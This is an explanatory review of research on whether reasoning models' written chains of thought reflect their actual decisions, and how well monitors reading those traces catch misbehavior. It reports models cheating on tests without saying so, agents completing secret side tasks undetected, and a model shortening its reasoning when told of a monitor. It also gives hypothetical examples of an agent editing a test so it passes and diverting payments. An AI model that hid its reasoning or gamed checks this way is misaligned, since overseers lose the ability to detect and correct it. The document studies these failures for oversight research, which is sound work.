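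Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth and that this could hide some or all of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied with the comparison to GPT-4's depth that Sheffield and colleagues quote. His statement, as translated in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), leaves open whether Astra loops, because a looped network can have any depth. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture. The effect of pretraining in OpenAI's later study is consistent with that description.

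*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) examines whether looping explains why Astra writes shorter reasoning. The Chinese publication 机器之心 summarizes the answer as no. On this view, a stronger model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and goes back less often. Raschka points out that within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Luna writes 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is hiding its reasoning.

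This is a good argument against blaming looping without evidence. However, the explanation doesn't rule out hidden reasoning, because a model may need fewer written steps when it does more of the work internally. Researchers could test the effect of looping directly by running open models that use it with the same weights but fewer rounds. If the rounds perform step-by-step calculation, accuracy should fall most on problems with many dependent steps and least on questions of fact.

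### Recognition or hidden deliberation

When a model succeeds without visible reasoning, it may have recognized the answer or deliberated inside the network, and its score is the same either way. Suppose the agent in the booking example goes straight to the table of month lengths and repairs it. It may have matched "28 February" to many similar bugs or followed the two dates through the code within a single pass.

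An agent that relies on recognition should do well on long but familiar problems and fail on unfamiliar ones, even short ones. If it deliberates silently, it should cope with new problems until they require more steps than it can perform in one pass. To test which one an agent is doing, a researcher could keep the date in the failing test and move the fault from the month table to the code that adds up the nights. An agent that still edits the table has probably recognized the wrong pattern, like the models that applied the birthday paradox to a question about counting rooms. If the agent fixes the right code, the result is harder to interpret, because it may only have learned a finer pattern.

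The lookup chains are better evidence of hidden deliberation. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, so unless the same chains appeared in training, Astra had no familiar answer to recognize. It followed up to ten links without an error. A network can combine neighboring links in pairs, as with the shuffled cups, so Astra may not have taken them one at a time. Either way, it must have computed intermediate results that it never wrote down.

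The researchers who tested Astra added a row of counting numbers ("1, 2, 3" and so on) to the prompt as meaningless filler. With 500 numbers, its accuracy in competition mathematics rose by about 12 points (95% interval 10 to 15), so luck is an unlikely explanation. Because the model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel, the filler gives it more positions at which to compute side by side, but no extra layers. Recalling a stored answer shouldn't require those extra positions, so Astra probably works out part of the solution. Filler had little effect on most of the other tasks, and it lowered accuracy on a set of numerical strategy questions. In an older experiment cited by Li and colleagues, a model that wrote dots gained nothing, so the ability to use filler may be fairly new.

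Jenner and colleagues point out that Ruoss and colleagues' chess network resembles Leela in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead. Its rating therefore measures how well a network can play without an external search, which may be better than recognition alone could achieve. Lin and colleagues' finding makes deliberation and recognition harder to distinguish, because a network that weighs several moves in parallel compares options, as in deliberation, but not one after another.

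To find out which process produced an answer, researchers have to alter the computation inside the model, as Jenner and colleagues did. This is harder with a language model, because a step in an argument has no fixed location to examine, such as the square a chess piece moves to. Only OpenAI has Astra's weights, so outside researchers can't do this for Astra. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier work that partly predicted a language model's later words from its internal state at an earlier word, but that work did not focus on whether this information affected what the model wrote next.

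## Tests of whether the written reasoning determines the decision

Altering the computation inside a language model is difficult, but researchers can edit its written reasoning if they have the full trace and can make the model continue from the edited version. They do this to test whether the reasoning influences the decision or whether the model would have made the same decision anyway. They also check whether signs of the decision appear inside the network before the model starts writing.

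### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked with a model of 175 billion weights and eight multiple-choice tests. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. The researchers changed them in four ways:

- They cut the chain after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
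- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.

If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut short, the missing text did not determine that answer. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Ranking the eight tests by how often inserted mistakes changed the answer gave almost the same order. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the model was not relying on a code hidden in its phrasing. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy compared with giving no reasoning.

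How much the answers depended on the written reasoning was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, it raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other test except algebra. The reasoning must have made nearly as many correct answers wrong as it corrected.

Removing part of a model's reasoning tests whether the model needs that text, while inserting a mistake tests whether it follows what is written in its trace. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. On a task of spotting anachronisms, removing the chain changed at most 20% of each model's answers, but a misleading chain changed more than half. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought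 Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar contrast in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Cutting the end of the trace did less damage than inserting a wrong final value, which the models often copied. A model that follows an inserted mistake may therefore not have needed its own reasoning to reach an answer.

### Planted errors on easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted a single error into reasoning chains that had led to correct answers, deleted everything after the error, and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then got the answer wrong.

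| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama mostly did not follow errors in the written reasoning on easy questions, but did so much more often on hard ones. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning starts to constrain the answer as a task approaches the limit of the model's ability. Their best evidence comes from the 29 MMLU subjects, which all use the same format. Gemma followed the error 7.5% of the time on high-school psychology questions and 53.7% of the time on questions about global facts.

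In the paper's statistical model, difficulty accounts for almost all of the explained variation and the kind of error for hardly any. This understates the effect of the kind of error on at least one task, multistep arithmetic, where Gemma went wrong after 64.5% of altered numbers but only 18.6% of errors in words. The BBH figures are probably too high, because automatic scoring sometimes marked right answers wrong. Two people who checked a random sample put Gemma's rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the original labels. Their rates for MMLU and grade-school mathematics were lower still, at 15% and zero.

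DeepSeek-R1-Distill is the only reasoning model of the three, and Jia and Mu credit its low rates to training that taught it to check its work. However, they planted the errors in the steps it writes after its thinking block, when it may already have settled on an answer, so the figures don't show how it would handle an error in the thinking itself. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, did insert misleading steps in the thinking, and a later paper describes their result as selective faithfulness.

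### Swapping an agent's reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran the most direct test on agents in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their agent has to move unlocked log files to an archive and leave locked files alone. From time to time, the agent gets a message that a file's lock has changed, without the new state, so it must work out from the history which files are locked. They took 400 saved decisions for each of two models and varied only the text just before the command. The table shows the share of attempted moves and deletions that broke the rule.

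| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, one for each token of the model's reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| Correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

These percentages come from small numbers of attempts (three violations in 52 and two in 46 with the model's own reasoning), but the drop is much too large to be luck. Surprisingly, agents given the correct table still often moved files that it listed as locked. Their own reasoning evidently did more than establish the facts, and presumably they also used it to work out which commands the rule allowed.

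Mouseli and Moayedi also made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. When given reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Neither model ever moved it when given its own reasoning for the locked version. When the researchers kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. However, swapping the reasoning made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B when the lock had changed since the start.

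Rewriting only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The agents seem to follow the plan a trace arrives at more than any single fact in it. This matters for the booking agent test proposed in the introduction. If a researcher changes the sentence that blames the month table but leaves a later line about editing that table, the agent may well still edit it, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the trace had no influence.

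Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, got a similar result with gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key and reach a goal on a small grid. They combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, then made the model choose a direction. The model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the direction that matched the inserted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the direction it had originally chosen for that prompt.

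### Predicting the decision before the reasoning starts

A network's internal state at any token is a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from that list. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to call a tool, it can take the form

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

where $x$ is the internal state, $w$ is a list of weights learned from examples, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of a tool call. The researchers record $x$ just before the model starts to reason, wait to see what it does, and test the probe on cases that they left out of its training.

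Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two collections of requests. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen case that ended in a tool call above a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three.

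Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. One of the collections mixes requests that suit the available tool with requests that don't, and a program might distinguish them by wording alone. A fairer baseline is a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi used one when they probed Qwen3-8B for information about which files were locked. The probe's accuracy was 0.79 and the classifier's was 0.77, so the probe found little that couldn't be predicted from the words alone.

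Prediction gets harder where reasoning is more useful. Cox and colleagues probed their models at the last token before the chain of thought. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy without → with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% → 87.8% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.996 | 89.8% → 88.6% |
| Judging claims about sports | 0.956 | 77.8% → 89.0% |
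| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% → 89.6% |

On logical deduction the other four models' probes did worse still, with scores from 0.69 to 0.78.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each stage of a model's trace, they tried to predict its final answer with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by having another model read the trace so far. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, long before the model reading the trace could tell what the answer would be. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved as the trace went on. They improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, while a moderate gap remained for GPT-OSS.

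Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy, which shows that much of its MMLU reasoning was unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues call that reasoning performative, but they had told the reader not to name an answer until the trace pointed to one. A person who checks a confident guess before announcing it would produce the same gap between probe and reader. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered less than half as often per step when the probe was confident throughout, which suggests that its visible doubts usually reflected real uncertainty.

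### Why a predictable decision may not be settled

A decision can be predictable because the reasoning reliably leads to it. A probe might learn that when failing tests mention 28 February, the agent usually repairs the month table. Its predictions would usually be correct even if the agent read the code afresh each time and would have repaired something else had the fault been elsewhere. A researcher has to give the agent a reason to change its decision to find out whether that decision is already settled.

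Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at many points in its reasoning on their grid and made it choose a direction. Its preference changed six times on average, and the last change typically came about halfway through the trace. They then added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This sentence switched the preference every time when the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preference 9.6% of the time overall. The model may have taken the added sentence as an instruction, but its decision was still open to change.

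Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the model's internal state instead. They computed the average difference between states that preceded tool calls and states that did not, then added a multiple of it to the model's state. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the requests. An unrelated change of similar size reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool controlled the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. After the change, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so.

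They take such cases as a sign that the model decides first and justifies the decision afterwards. But they kept applying the change while the model was reasoning, so it could have altered the reasoning and, through it, the decision. The results for Qwen3-4B seem to fit this second explanation better. On one collection, the change reversed 49% of tool calls and 62% of refusals to call a tool when the model reasoned, but only 18% and 29% when it did not. If the reasoning merely justified a finished decision, turning it off should not have made the decision so much harder to reverse.

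Other attempts to change decisions by altering a model's internal state have been less successful. Cox and colleagues could often reverse the answers of ordinary models, but rarely those of the one reasoning model they tried. Okcu and colleagues could read from the last dozen tokens how firmly their agent favored one direction, but pushing the state toward a chosen direction worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, or doesn't use at the point where researchers intervene.

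The point at which a model decides also varies with the task. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model at four points in its reasoning as it chose whether to act or abstain, and found that the decision formed late. It also warns that a probe at the end of a trace may only detect what the model has just written.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, tested faithfulness without altering the trace. The researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer A. If the model then switched to A, the hint had probably influenced it, and they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. The models often acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models,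 but that comparison used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree.

These experiments show that a trace can leave out a cause of the answer, but they don't show that the rest of the trace had no effect. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete traces as unfaithful, since no short text can record everything a network computes. Many of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models.

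A model can use a clue like "the answer is A" without writing about it, because it can take the clue in in a single pass. METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), therefore repeated Anthropic's test with 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, and another hid it in an email exchange about a donkey eating pasta. METR chose mathematics problems that the models always failed without a clue, and asked for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer, so a correct answer almost certainly meant the model had used the clue.

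METR also distinguished two standards of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace meets the relaxed standard because it contains every major step from the clue to the answer, but it fails the strict one because it gives a false source for the calculation.

The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on hard clues, but almost perfect by the relaxed standard whenever they needed written reasoning to decipher the clue. METR found only three of 21,272 such runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned a clue. Another model, which saw the problem and the trace but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on trivial clues, probably because clue use is easy to detect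 when a model struggles with a hard problem in its trace and then produces the right number.

The models normally ignored many of the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them cooperate. That prompt may also have made them more open. The result also depends on how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, but a model that can do as much as GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought could probably decipher some of the harder clues without writing anything.

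### How people explain their own decisions

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar case about people in their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings and never mentioned position, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused a choice, so they offer a cause that sounds plausible.

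K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon explained in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) when people's reports of their own thinking deserve more trust. People who say aloud what they are attending to while they solve a problem are usually accurate, and speaking slows them down but otherwise does little to change how they solve it. Reports become less reliable when people have to explain their reasons or reconstruct them later. People can report little about recognition at any time, because they become aware of its result but not of the steps behind it. By this standard, the chess players who thought aloud gave more reliable reports than the lieutenant who credited a sixth sense for leaving the burning house.

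The hint experiments resemble the stockings study because in both, a simple influence affects the choice but doesn't appear in the explanation. METR's difficult clues are more like a problem that someone solves aloud, where the intermediate results have to be put into words. This comparison gives some reason to expect a trace to be more informative about a long calculation than about a choice the model recognized at once. It doesn't show how often traces mislead, or whether models and people leave things out for the same reasons.

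Written reasoning also differs from thinking aloud because the model then uses what it has written. It is closer to long division on paper, where a wrong digit in one line makes the next line wrong.

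## Monitoring tests: what reasoning traces add to oversight

Even an incomplete reasoning trace can help a monitor, which needs only enough evidence to tell harmful runs from harmless ones. Researchers have begun to measure how many more harmful runs a monitor catches when it can read the reasoning.

### Why serious misbehavior might show in the text

Korbak and colleagues set out the main theoretical reason to expect traces to help in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

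1. The most serious misbehavior, such as sabotaging a project without anyone noticing, requires planning and a long series of dependent steps.
2. A transformer can perform only a limited number of such steps in one pass, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.
3. People can understand what it writes, because pretraining on human text gives a model a strong tendency to use words in their normal senses.
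4. A monitor that reads the text can therefore detect the misbehavior.

The second step has the most support because it follows from the theory of serial depth, but it applies to fewer tasks as models get better at working without a chain of thought. An agent can also put an intermediate result in a code comment or a saved file, which a monitor will miss if it reads only the reasoning trace.

The third step could fail if training changes how models write, as it did mildly with R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese.

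The fourth step may fail even if the first three hold, because they guarantee that some of the model's working appears in the text, but not that the incriminating part does. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this and also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. As people trust agents with more important work, a single careless or hostile action can do more damage.

### Needing to write and tending to write

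A model may write out its reasoning because it cannot do the task otherwise, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity, or merely because it tends to, which they call propensity. Researchers can tell the two apart by making the model attempt the task without writing out its reasoning. If it still succeeds, the reasoning it usually writes for that task comes from propensity.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests of this kind on dangerous abilities. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A developer who bases this argument on reading the model's chain of thought also has to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without a chain of thought.

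Whether misbehavior requires written reasoning matters most when a trace looks clean. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 run out of 100, and harmless runs never look suspicious. If the misbehavior requires written reasoning and is visible in 99% of the traces from those runs, a clean trace reduces the chance of misbehavior to about 1 in 10,000. If the agent can misbehave without writing about it, and writes about it only half the time, the chance is still about 1 in 200. A trace that openly discusses cheating is strong evidence of misbehavior in either case.

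Several of the agents in earlier sections did about as well without visible reasoning, and GPT-5.5 wrote most single shell commands correctly without it. On steps like these, a model can act without writing out its reasoning, so a trace that shows nothing wrong is reassuring only to the extent that the model habitually writes its reasoning down anyway.

However, an agent that can do an ordinary task without written reasoning may still need it to do a harmful version. Training may give a model practice on millions of ordinary repairs, until it recognizes the right action at once, but little practice at hiding a fault in one. Hiding a fault might therefore still require deliberation.

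Cheating on tests is a likely exception, because training can reward it repeatedly if it goes undetected. After enough repetition, a model may recognize a chance to cheat and take it without deliberating. AISI reports that every model it has checked for cheating attempted it, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. This finding fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since a model could also have deliberated without showing it in the chain of thought.

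### Two harmful choices in the booking program

The agent that has to fix the failing test in the hotel's booking program could change the test to expect one night instead of repairing the table of month lengths. The test would then pass, but the hotel would undercharge guests who stay over 29 February.

This choice requires only one familiar edit and no intermediate results, so the trace might be empty or contain only a note that the expected value needs updating. But the record of the agent's actions still shows the edit. A monitor can see that the agent changed the test instead of the program, and can check that the original test was right.

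Suppose an agent tries to divert a small part of each guest's payment to another account while keeping the hotel's books balanced. It has to work out how payments, refunds, taxes and monthly reports depend on one another, which might take a programmer a day or more. Estimates of GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT horizon go up to only an hour, so the agent would very probably have to write down intermediate results somewhere.

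Even then, the text might not reveal the purpose, because an agent can decide to steal without reasoning at length. The agent could write pages about making the reports agree without mentioning why they would otherwise disagree, and the monitor would have to infer the motive from the details. The agent might also split the work into steps short enough to do without written reasoning, storing its progress in the program itself. Each step would then leave a change in the code that a monitor could examine.

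### Three kinds of test and one score

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests, run in 24 environments, that ask a monitor to work out something about a model's behavior. There are three kinds:

- Intervention tests change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to the prompt. If the model then behaves differently, the monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the hint was the cause.
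- Process tests use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a fact about the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. The monitor has to predict that fact.

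The score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, defines it as

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores zero. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one with rates of 90% and 95% scores 0.855. Accuracy is misleading when misbehavior is rare, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is almost always right.

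The score doesn't show how many alarms will be false. Suppose 10 runs in 10,000 are harmful. A monitor with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 95% catches nine of them and raises about 500 false alarms. Another with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 90% has the same score but raises about 1,000. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if having the model try again takes few resources.

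### Longer reasoning and smaller models

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. The clearest exception was a test of whether monitors can detect a model's reasoning about pleasing the user, where scores were very low.

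Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. The theory of the value of computation leaves out this benefit because it covers only improvements in the agent's own decision. Even if doubling an agent's reasoning never changes what it does, the extra text may help a monitor see what the agent is about to do and why. A developer who lowers the effort setting because the score stays the same may lose that evidence.

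The result doesn't show how much of the text the models needed. Longer reasoning could reveal more because models have to write down intermediate results on harder problems, or because a model that writes more has more chances to mention something it could have left out. Only the first explanation is very reassuring about a model with a reason to withhold information. In METR's experiment with difficult clues, models almost always showed their steps when they needed writing to decipher the clue, which is better evidence that the text was necessary.

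OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to about 100, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at several effort settings. A smaller model at higher effort could often match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. A developer who chooses the smaller model has to pay for more computation and may accept slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Users may also wait longer for an answer.

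OpenAI trained each model only once, and one middle-sized model fit the trend poorly, so luck in training may have affected the comparison. OpenAI also measured ability on mathematics, science and programming problems, where extra reasoning often makes up for a smaller model. The tax could be much higher for an agent that relies on recognition, because a smaller model may never have learned the patterns it needs.

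Developers can also get more text to monitor by questioning a model after it finishes a task. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while leaving their earlier reasoning in the prompt. Monitors did better when they could read the models' reasoning about these questions, especially if the original reasoning effort had been low. The models' answers alone helped less. This approach adds little overhead because developers can reserve it for suspicious runs. But if an agent chose its action by immediate recognition, its later explanation may be a plausible reconstruction, like the shoppers' explanations for their choice of stockings.

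### Agents with a second task

OpenAI's suite measures many kinds of behavior, some of them harmless. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested behavior closer to sabotage. METR gave agents a main task, such as looking up an election result or doing a machine-learning exercise, and a secret side task to complete without alerting a monitor. It used six main tasks and nine side tasks. The side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to installing software with a known security flaw.

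Each monitor received the main task and the record of the run, and estimated how likely it was that the agent was doing something else. METR set the alarm threshold so that each monitor wrongly flagged 5% of runs in which the agent had only a main task. METR then counted how many successful side tasks each monitor caught with and without access to the agent's reasoning, and averaged the results across monitors.

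| Agent | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning | Reduction in missed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 52% | 80% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | 21% |

METR originally reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5. In July 2026 it corrected the catch rates, which reduced the gain to 28 points, but the summary at the start of its post still gives the old figure.

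METR suggests two reasons why reasoning traces helped monitors less with Claude than with GPT-5. It had GPT-5's full traces but only summaries of Claude's, and a summary may omit the sentence that reveals the side task. Monitors also often caught Claude from its actions alone, so the traces had less to add. The corrected figures weaken this second explanation. Monitors without reasoning missed 28% of Claude's successful side tasks, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet the summaries reduced those misses by only about a fifth. Perhaps the remaining runs were unusually hard to detect. Comparing how well monitors do with full traces and with summaries of the same runs would show how much the summaries lose.

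The comparison between the two agents is also rough, because METR counted only successful side tasks that the monitors could process, and these differed between agents. The alarm thresholds were unstable too, since even with 120 harmless runs, a 5% false alarm rate depends on about six of them. Some of METR's margins of error spanned about 50 points. The direction of the GPT-5 result is plausible, but the size of the gain could easily change with other tasks.

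As the monitor, GPT-5 tended to miss side tasks that the agent could do mostly in its reasoning and then finish with one small action, such as recording a number. Nearly all the evidence in these runs is in the trace. If a later model can do the same calculation without writing it out, a monitor will have little evidence even with access to the reasoning.

Monitors also missed problems even when they had enough evidence. They often described an agent's odd behavior correctly but judged it harmless. Better instructions or a more capable model may help in these cases more than showing the monitor more text.

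### GPT-6 Astra and the December report

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low CoT controllability across the leading models, meaning they have trouble changing what their reasoning shows. The company sees this as good. It gives a monitor more reason to trust that reasoning.

Controllability had risen by September 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. Forkast reports figures of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. High controllability means that a model can follow instructions about its reasoning. This is not misbehavior, but it makes the earlier study less reassuring.

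Astra also did worse on the monitorability tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" from previous models. Astra scored significantly lower than Sol at most output lengths, so shorter output alone can't explain the decline. At similar lengths, Astra's text seems to contain less of what a monitor needs. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested the model both under normal conditions and with incentives to avoid detection. The standard tests also showed the decrease.

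Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that, in one evaluation, merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. This suggests that how much Astra writes depends on who might read it. OpenAI said it would deploy Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring, which may catch more incidents but cannot recover any reasoning that Astra leaves out.

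OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company has seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text. It concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning, as the necessity argument predicts. However, the range of such tasks grows as models get better at working without a chain of thought, and Astra is far better at this than earlier models. Concealed reasoning would also be hard to find, so the failure to find any is only moderate evidence against it.

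Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, but a model can behave better while becoming harder to monitor. This is a problem because developers rely partly on monitoring to find out how a model behaves. Six days after the system card was published, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring alongside the results.

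AISI found a similar trend across developers. In May 2026, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how advances in AI could weaken oversight. In the December report, Taylor and colleagues write that some properties that monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had expected.

AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, 凤凰网 reports, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This is encouraging for the oversight of long tasks, where an agent has many chances to mention what it is trying to leave out. The finding concerns explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often models omit such content in normal use. It also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether a monitor is present.

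Tests by OpenAI and AISI indicate that recent models can evade some monitors when researchers instruct them to. However, the monitor in AISI's tests caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline in its effectiveness will reverse by itself.

### Will the habit of writing last?

Models may keep explaining themselves even when they don't need to. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose at first, then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues that training with automatically checked answers can make reasoning more monitorable even when that isn't the goal. This may be because such training rewards reasoning that leads to right answers, and clear text about the task often does.

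We can't tell from two training runs what larger ones will do, and Astra's results show that the trend across models can go the other way. Developers can also weaken the habit by accident. Korbak and colleagues mention penalties for long reasoning, which encourage a model to skip steps it can do silently. Rewards for reasoning that looks harmless could be worse, because a model might learn to leave out the thoughts that a monitor most needs to see. OpenAI's November study also linked reinforcement learning to greater controllability.

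Comparing models over time requires running the same tests on each. OpenAI has added results to the system cards of several earlier models. It has also released much of its test suite, so other developers can report comparable figures. Some tests depend on private or restricted data, which limits how fully outsiders can repeat them.

### What actions can show

A monitor does not have to rely on the trace alone. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of actions, outputs and other available evidence. METR's monitors caught about half of GPT-5's successful side tasks and nearly three-quarters of Claude's without seeing any reasoning. In the booking program, a monitor can see that the agent changed a test, regardless of how the agent decided to change it.

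Monitoring actions is especially useful when an agent can choose what to do by pattern recognition, without written reasoning. The agent can choose a harmful command in one pass, but it still has to issue the command before anything happens. If the software checks each tool call before running it, a monitor can block the harmful one even when the reasoning trace is empty.

This protection depends on the monitor's ability to recognize harm. Changing a test is suspicious if the task is to repair a program, but normal if the task is to update the tests. A subtle security weakness can look like an ordinary mistake, and the trace may be the only evidence that the agent introduced it deliberately. That distinction matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to use, but little to the hotel until someone exploits the weakness.

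METR also found that agents more often completed side tasks undetected when their time horizons were long compared with the monitor's, at least when the monitor could not read their reasoning. A stronger monitor therefore helps, but a developer may have no model that is both as capable as its newest one and more trusted. OpenAI found that extra reasoning time improved a monitor's performance more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only the agent's actions. Traces may therefore be particularly valuable when a weaker model has to oversee a stronger one.

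Many of METR's agents behaved in obviously suspicious ways, and METR had not trained them for the two-task setup or worked hard to get their best performance. A monitor that sees only actions could catch a more practiced agent much less often.

### Training models to write informative traces

Developers can also try to train models to produce more useful traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tested an explicit training objective for monitorability, which improved results across the settings tested, both in models whose monitorability had declined and in models where it had not. The paper also links these gains to greater faithfulness, which is some evidence that the models did more than learn a style that scores well with monitors.

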